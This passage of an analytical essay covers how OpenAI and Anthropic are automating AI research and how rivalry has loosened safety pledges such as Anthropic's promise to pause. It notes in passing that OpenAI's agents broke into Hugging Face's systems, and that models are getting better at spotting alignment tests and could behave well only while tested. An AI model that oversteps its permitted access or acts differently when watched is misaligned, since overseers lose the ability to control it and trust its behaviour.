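| 24 months | 44.5 | 88.5 | 11 months |

Customers would barely notice the difference after six months. After two years, the faster company would have done twice as much research as its rival, which would need almost another year to reach the same point. An executive who believed these numbers would put good people on speeding up research as early as possible, even if this year's products suffered.

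The example assumes that the companies learn nothing from each other and that their growth rates last for two years. But a slower company can hire its rival's staff and copy its methods. Research may also get harder. Suppose each new generation of models doubles research speed, and the first takes 12 months to build. If every generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take nine months and just under seven. If each needs three times as much, they take 18 and 27 months. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth. In METR's *Notes* in July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper on whether this feedback, in which models speed up the research that builds their successors, could sustain itself.

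Work that AI can't do also limits how much AI can speed up research. If people still have to do a fifth of the original work at human speed, research can never go more than five times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. Cutting that share to a tenth would raise the limit to ten times. Some of the remaining human work is supervision, such as reading what the AI did or deciding whether a new model is safe enough to help train the next. In a close race, a company would have a strong reason to cut that work too.

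### What Anthropic told investors

In thezvi, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 prospectus to mean that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

In the same document, Anthropic warned that self-improving models could pass flaws on to their successors, and that the flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

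Six weeks before the filing, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and concluded that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

"If at all" is hard to reconcile with a business plan that depends on self-improvement. The most charitable explanation is that Amodei was describing what the industry should do together, while Anthropic was describing in the prospectus what would happen to it if it held back alone. In the filing, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic said that his call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers may have wanted that sentence only to stop investors from treating an essay as a forecast, so it doesn't prove that Amodei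 was insincere. But because the prospectus is a legal document, it is the better guide to what Anthropic planned to do without an agreement to slow down.

The warning about rivals is weaker evidence than the plan. Companies going public usually list everything that might go wrong, and almost any of them could warn that it will lose business if its main project fails.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

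In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said OpenAI could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

OpenAI declared the first goal met on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026). By "research intern" it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said it was making strong progress towards the March 2028 goal.

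OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result. A system that "can" do a task may still fail at it most of the time. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report gives estimated success rates for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between March and October, these rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

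An AI assistant can be very useful even if it fails at about two thirds of its day-long tasks. If three attempts at a task were independent, at least one would succeed 73% of the time, though in practice an agent will often repeat the same mistake. A researcher also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. The success rate varied by task, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

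OpenAI's research staff logged 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June the agents had done less than the people, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using $23,000 a day.

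OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The researchers didn't actually have to give anything up, but their answers suggest how badly a team might feel it was falling behind if its company alone stopped using agents.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts of AI progress are too fast. On real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and real research is messier. METR, whose benchmark Naam criticises, similarly found in March that the maintainers of software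 projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a common automated test. Even so, success rates on OpenAI's half-day tasks doubled in seven months.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let them interview about 15 key staff. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

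That estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An outsider looking only at public models could have missed part of the acceleration.

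Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

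In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The two numbers are closer than they look, because a twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work would only double the overall speed if the rest did not change. In one of METR's July notes, Thomas Kwa argued from the eightfold rise in code that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

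METR's estimate could be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. It could also be too low for the coming year if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

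Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

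Both of his reasons depend on having competitors. The second is also a reasonable safety argument, since a published recipe could speed up companies that are less careful. But secrecy makes it harder for rivals to know how fast Anthropic is moving, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can't see each other's progress find it harder to keep to a slower pace.

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR later found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

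Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. When METR's findings came out on 5 November, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold already, according to thezvi. McCandlish left the question open, saying that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing and where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat.

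That leaves Anthropic to judge whether it has crossed its own threshold, while it competes with companies that would gain if it slowed down. METR's estimate of a doubling, mostly because of AI, suggests that Anthropic has at least come close. Because most of METR's evidence has been removed, outsiders can't determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's prediction record

On 22 November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well successive models predicted the company's own code. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text in pretraining, the stage before they are trained to follow instructions or reason. Pachocki's measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking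 mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose from 37% to 47%.

This measure, also called the loss, fell steeply in 2026, but AI progress as a whole may not have accelerated as much. thezvi points out that the loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI made most of its gains in that period by teaching models to reason after pretraining. The recent pace looks dramatic partly because pretraining had improved so slowly before. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact.

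The acceleration also does not show that AI was improving itself. Pachocki attributed it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. METR, however, credited AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic and ruled out faster growth in compute. The two companies may really differ, or the conclusions may differ because of the measures used, since Anthropic's index also captures what models learn after pretraining.

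Pachocki expects automation to become much more important soon. His team had been posing open problems in mathematics to models for more than a year when a better model solved one after another. He thinks the same could happen to research on pretraining as early as 2027, because researchers in that field have often missed simple ideas for years. The comparison is plausible but imperfect, because the experiments needed to test a new training method cost far more than checking a proof by computer. He proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure.

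### Competition or the original plan

METR's estimates give a rough idea of how much progress a company would lose if it alone gave up automated research. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would fall from twice its old rate to about 1.2 times. In six months, it would lose almost five months of progress at the old rate, or about two and a half months at its current rate. The leading companies are often only weeks apart, so the leader would probably lose its place. If rivals' AI kept improving, the gap would widen further.

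This supports the view that competition now leaves companies little choice, but it doesn't explain why they chose the goal. Altman announced OpenAI's dates in October 2025, before Google's Gemini 3 led him to declare a code red and before Anthropic's coding business grew rapidly in early 2026. OpenAI cut or delayed many other projects in response to those rivals, but it seems not to have changed this goal. It declared the intern finished in the month Altman had named and kept March 2028 as the date for the researcher. Rivals may still have influenced the original plan, since they were already strong in 2025.

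OpenAI also gives reasons for automating research that would apply even if it had no rivals. It hopes to make advanced AI cheaper, and it writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The safety reason predates the current race. "Introducing Superalignment" (July 2023) announced OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, although the company disbanded the team responsible within a year.

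The hope is reasonable, since an agent that can find a flaw in a training program may also find one in a model's behaviour. But automation is likely to help capabilities first. An agent can check whether a new training method lowers the loss and then try again, whereas testing whether a model is honest is much harder. In another of METR's notes, from November, Uzay Girit and colleagues found that recent models are getting better at distinguishing tests of alignment from tests of capability, so they could behave well only when their alignment is being tested. Pachocki himself thinks progress on alignment and monitoring will probably be too slow to allow the full acceleration that AI could bring to pretraining.

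Between January and September, the working weeks that OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the increase came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. But this measures only people's time, and when agents do much of the research, the share of compute that goes to safety matters at least as much.

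Sceptics have a simpler explanation, which is that talk of self-improving AI is marketing. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", according to Scientific American. Anthropic's June warning came days after it had confidentially filed to go public, and saying that it may soon build self-improving AI can make a company more attractive to investors. But METR's later findings make it hard to dismiss the whole idea as marketing, because METR takes no payment for its work and its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi.

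Both companies probably wanted to automate AI research anyway, but competition has given them a much stronger reason to do it quickly. OpenAI says that it doesn't know how to achieve full self-improvement safely and that its reporting should not be read as an intention to pursue it. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision. A developer with no rivals might want the same thing, but it could wait for people to check every important step without the risk of being overtaken.

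## How safety commitments changed as rivals advanced

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

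Keeping this promise would reduce the number of teams in a race and the enmity between them, because a follower would join the leader. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, both changes usually lower the chance of disaster.

OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious or how close it was to AGI. The promise also applied only if the rival would reach AGI before OpenAI, and in the same charter OpenAI committed itself to staying at the cutting edge. OpenAI would therefore not have to help a rival as long as it was ahead or believed it was. Amodei's view that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two nearly meets the promise's condition, but OpenAI could answer that it is just as close.

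OpenAI repeated the promise in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. It left the promise out of the principles it published in April 2026, according to Euronews (2026). That month, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. If no single project is going to win, a promise to assist the winner no longer applies. But dropping the promise also meant OpenAI would not have to explain it to future shareholders, which would have been awkward.

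### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that set out which safeguards were needed for which dangerous capabilities. The policy had a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter protection than the last. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before reaching the next level. This early commitment did not depend on a rival being ahead.

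The table lists the revisions that matter most here, drawn from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but allowed six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
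| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause with commitments that depend on rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Added that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the definition of a dramatic acceleration in AI research |

Anthropic gave technical reasons for the first two changes. It said that testing every three months had led teams to value frequent tests over thorough ones. It also said that it had finished one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025 it argued that the main danger at level 3 came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month that it first applied level 3 safeguards.

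Anthropic's safety policy made allowance for competitors' actions before 2026. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, the company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It would first have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

In February 2026, Anthropic made this concern the basis of the whole policy. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He added that unilateral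 commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as only one reason for changing the company's commitments. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, though the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The US government had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the protection that Anthropic had imagined for later levels might also be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND describes security able to stop the most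 capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". It had met its level 3 standard alone and at reasonable cost. The revision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expected competition to make a pause too damaging, but it does not show that a pause had already harmed the company.

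### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter industry-wide standard only in the circumstances set out in an appendix on competitors. These circumstances involve "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

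| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
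| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and cannot show that its model is safe | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from what the other rows leave out. It also describes the race people worry about most. Like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, Anthropic could take more risks when a rival is close, because its duty to delay ends when it loses its lead.

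Anthropic does not say how large a lead must be to count as significant. Suppose it is four months ahead and counts any lead above two months as significant. If it delays while its rivals keep working at their usual pace, its commitment to delay will lapse after about two months. With the same lead, a company that counted only leads above four months as significant would not have to delay at all.

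On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it had met the July version's threshold for a highly capable model, based on what it expects from future models. A model meets that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. OpenAI is automating its own research, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the threshold. It would be equally hard to show that every close competitor can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic therefore appears to have reached its most serious threshold without triggering a duty to delay.

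Anthropic still promises to keep searchable records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports, with outside review in some cases. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Under the February version, if Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' systems already create the same risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

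Critics say the revision broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter there recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had said the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. A board member has since used the same image to describe what Anthropic wants to avoid, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky replied to the commenter that he had always seen such policies mainly as a route to regulation, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses in case a careless developer was close to pulling ahead.

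The critics' best point is that Anthropic's board can change the policy whenever it likes after consulting the Trust, so even the 2023 version bound the company only for as long as its leaders agreed with it. That version did make changing course harder, since Anthropic had to withdraw the promise publicly and explain why. But some people had apparently relied on the promise when they chose where to work, and a plain statement that it could lapse would have served them better.

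### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conditions

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

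Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one developer used them.

These clauses put the burden of proof in different places. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can show that a rival's release justifies a change. Anthropic has to follow the industry-wide standard only if it can show that rivals are far behind or are careful themselves. When companies hide their strongest models, both kinds of evidence are hard to get, so OpenAI's clause favours caution and Anthropic's favours speed. But OpenAI's clause is about relaxing safeguards for a particular danger, whereas Anthropic's is about delaying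 development altogether, which would be a far greater sacrifice.

### How a conditional promise can unravel

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down alone makes a sacrifice that achieves nothing. A conditional promise protects a company from doing this. It can also give rivals a reason to be careful, because the company promises to be careful if they are.

How well the argument works depends on the danger. Suppose three companies each block 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and then one releases a model that blocks only 50%. Attackers will choose that model, so the other two could lower their protection to 60% without making attacks much easier. OpenAI's clause might permit this. But if the first company then returns to 95%, the other two will have the weakest models, and neither can reduce the danger alone, because attackers would use the other's model. A clause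 that lets a company lower its safeguards therefore needs a matching rule for when it must restore them.

The argument is weaker when the danger is that a company loses control of its own AI. If two careless developers each run an independent 10% risk of this, the chance that at least one fails is 19%. The second adds almost as much danger as the first, so it can't excuse itself by saying that the risk was already there. Restraint by one firm is nearly useless in Fudenberg and Koh's model because only the leader creates the hazard. It achieves more in Gan's model, where every lab can cause a catastrophe.

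Conditional promises can also fail without anyone breaking them. If each company promises to be careful once it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are, they can all keep their word whether they all race or are all careful. As in the stag hunt, each company needs assurance about the others. That assurance is harder to get because the condition covers every close competitor, so a single secretive company can keep it from ever being met. Even if four competitors each have an independent 80% chance of proving that they are careful, the chance that all four do so is only 41%.

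Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. Several changes would make its condition easier to check. It could define a significant lead in months, using a measure that rivals also publish, such as OpenAI's prediction record. It could let outsiders decide whether a rival is close, perhaps evaluators embedded at several developers. It could also reverse the burden of proof and delay unless those evaluators confirmed that a careless rival was close. A rival might still bluff about its progress, but evaluators working inside the company would make that harder.

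### The dispute with the Pentagon

Three days after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, the US government punished it for refusing to give up two other limits.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That July, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It was the first frontier AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks. In September, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

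Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions. But he argued that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Days later he nearly reversed his position, declaring the company a threat to national security.

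On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had traditionally used for foreign adversaries. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, are defence contractors, so the ban, taken literally, could have put Anthropic out of business.

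OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but Altman said the agreement also reflected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that existing law and its own control over how the models ran would protect those limits. After heavy criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could punish one supplier more easily because another was ready to take its place.

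### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and gone beyond what the first law allowed. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three measures. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, a claim the government later abandoned.

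MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin also saw a contradiction in the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model for sensitive work. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* notes that her ruling left the government free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic.

The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

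The decision depended on the word "manipulate". The first law covers only an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the second covers anyone who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even with good intentions. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's findings. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

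The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse argued that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

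The refusal seems to have cost Anthropic much less than it risked. The contract was worth about 1% of its annualised revenue at the end of February, and the appeals court noted that the company's valuation had since passed $900 billion. But Amodei could not have counted on that in February, when the government might have cut off Anthropic's suppliers as well as its sales. Evidently, a company leader can refuse a powerful customer even when a rival is ready to take the work.

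Anthropic's refusal to allow two uses of a finished model does not show that the same leader would accept a long delay, because the company could keep training its next model. A pause would have risked its place at the frontier, and Anthropic had concluded that same week that it could not promise to pause alone. The appeals court's ruling also makes the next refusal riskier, because other AI companies now know that the government can treat a safety restriction as a security risk.

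### Models that companies held back

AI companies have also given up sales by limiting who can use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so they could fix security flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. OpenAI has placed similar limits on GPT-6 Cyber. Both companies also run classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous biological requests and sometimes block legitimate ones.

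The cost of such restrictions is hard to measure because they also bring commercial benefits. The company can use the freed chips to earn money elsewhere, approved partners may pay well, and having a model too dangerous to sell to everyone is good publicity. Still, a company that cared only about this quarter's revenue would probably have sold Mythos Preview more widely.

That June, the government imposed a stricter limit, using export controls to restrict two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that users could bypass their security limits. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after agreeing on guardrails with the company, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. The restrictions delayed a frontier company, but a rule aimed at one developer also gives its competitors time to catch up.

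Holding a model back from customers does little to slow the race towards self-improving AI, because the developer can still use the model in its own research and could extend its lead in the meantime. OpenAI's two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face hack did interrupt development, but it was much shorter than the pause Anthropic's original policy might have required.

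## What leaders say they would prefer, and why they build anyway

Leaders of frontier AI companies had said they would have chosen a different course long before Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. Some wanted more time before AGI, while others mainly wanted to prevent one person from controlling it. All of them kept developing AI. The table lists the main statements and the kind of record each comes from.

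| Date | Leader | What he favoured | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Someone other than Google building AI first | Private email, later a court exhibit |
| 2018 | Musk | Building AGI faster than OpenAI could | Sworn testimony about a staff meeting |
| March 2023 | Musk | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | Public letter |
| May 2023 | Altman | Government licences for the most capable models | Senate testimony |
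| July 2025 | Amodei | Not enriching dictators, if he could avoid it and stay at the frontier | Leaked memo |
| 2025 | Hassabis | Keeping AI in the laboratory for longer | Newspaper interview |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | A pause, if every other developer joined | Television interview |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Five to ten years before AGI instead of one or two | Public discussion |
| July 2026 | Musk | Letting rivals review a model before its release | Magazine interview |
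| July 2026 | Hassabis | An industry body to test models before release | Essay |

This section gives more weight to private emails and leaked memos than to public statements. Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying, but several who testified about OpenAI own shares in the company.

### More time, if everyone agrees

Hassabis has given the most detail about what he would have preferred. He told the Guardian in 2025 that if he had had his way, "we would have left [AI] in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold, perhaps even curing cancer. Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025) reproduces the interview.

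At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He had long hoped that as AGI came close, the best researchers would join an AI version of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that governments fund jointly. They would take the final steps there with scientific rigour, while philosophers, economists and social scientists helped work out what people wanted from the technology.

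He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. A leader who insists on worldwide agreement will almost never have to act on his preference. But Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could pause together for a few months without such agreement.

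Hassabis also appeared on stage with Amodei that week and, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would need coordination. Earlier in the conversation, he had credited Google's return to the top of the rankings to its recovered "intensity and focus", and said that Google was getting used to moving models into products more and more quickly. He may well have been sincere in both remarks. He runs a division of Google, whose management had declared a code red over ChatGPT, so he probably had less freedom to hold back a product than an independent founder would.

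In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis said it "may be a good thing" that shortages of parts such as memory chips were slowing AI down. A shortage affects every developer at once, so no company has to trust its rivals to hold back.

Amodei told the Davos audience that he expected AI better than people at everything in perhaps one or two years, and wished he had five to ten. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, answered that he could just slow down. Amodei said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, something he was "very confident that we can work out".

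His answer explains why Anthropic would not wait five years, but not why Anthropic and Google could not agree on a delay of two or three months, which would have fitted within the American lead over China. If Amodei was right to be so confident about Hassabis, China was no obstacle to a delay that short.

That same month, Amodei published a long essay on the risks of AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed much of the essay but concluded that Amodei had essentially reaffirmed his commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. Amodei's wish for more time was fairly recent. Business Standard reports that in 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently on their own.

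### Musk and Altman change direction

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada earlier that month. A pause would have given a new competitor time to catch up, so his signature is poor evidence that he wanted AI to arrive later.

In July 2026, Musk told The Economist that AI developers should give competitors early access to their models to look for security risks. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to report them. They would also learn what other companies were about to release, which would help whichever company was behind.

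Altman's position has changed more often. In May 2023 he asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a release. A change of government may explain part of this, since the Trump administration was hostile to such rules. OpenAI's competitive standing had also changed. It led the field comfortably in 2023, when licences would have been hardest on newcomers, but by 2025 a delay for approval could have let a competitor overtake it.

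Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Altman wanted to keep the benefits of openness while building an emergency brake for the most advanced systems. OpenAI had recently interrupted training after the Hugging Face hack. It had also delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model because early evidence suggested that Astra could reach a "critical" level of hacking ability. The Astra delay supports Altman's statements better than his testimony does, because OpenAI accepted it while its rivals carried on.

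### What the lawsuit brought out

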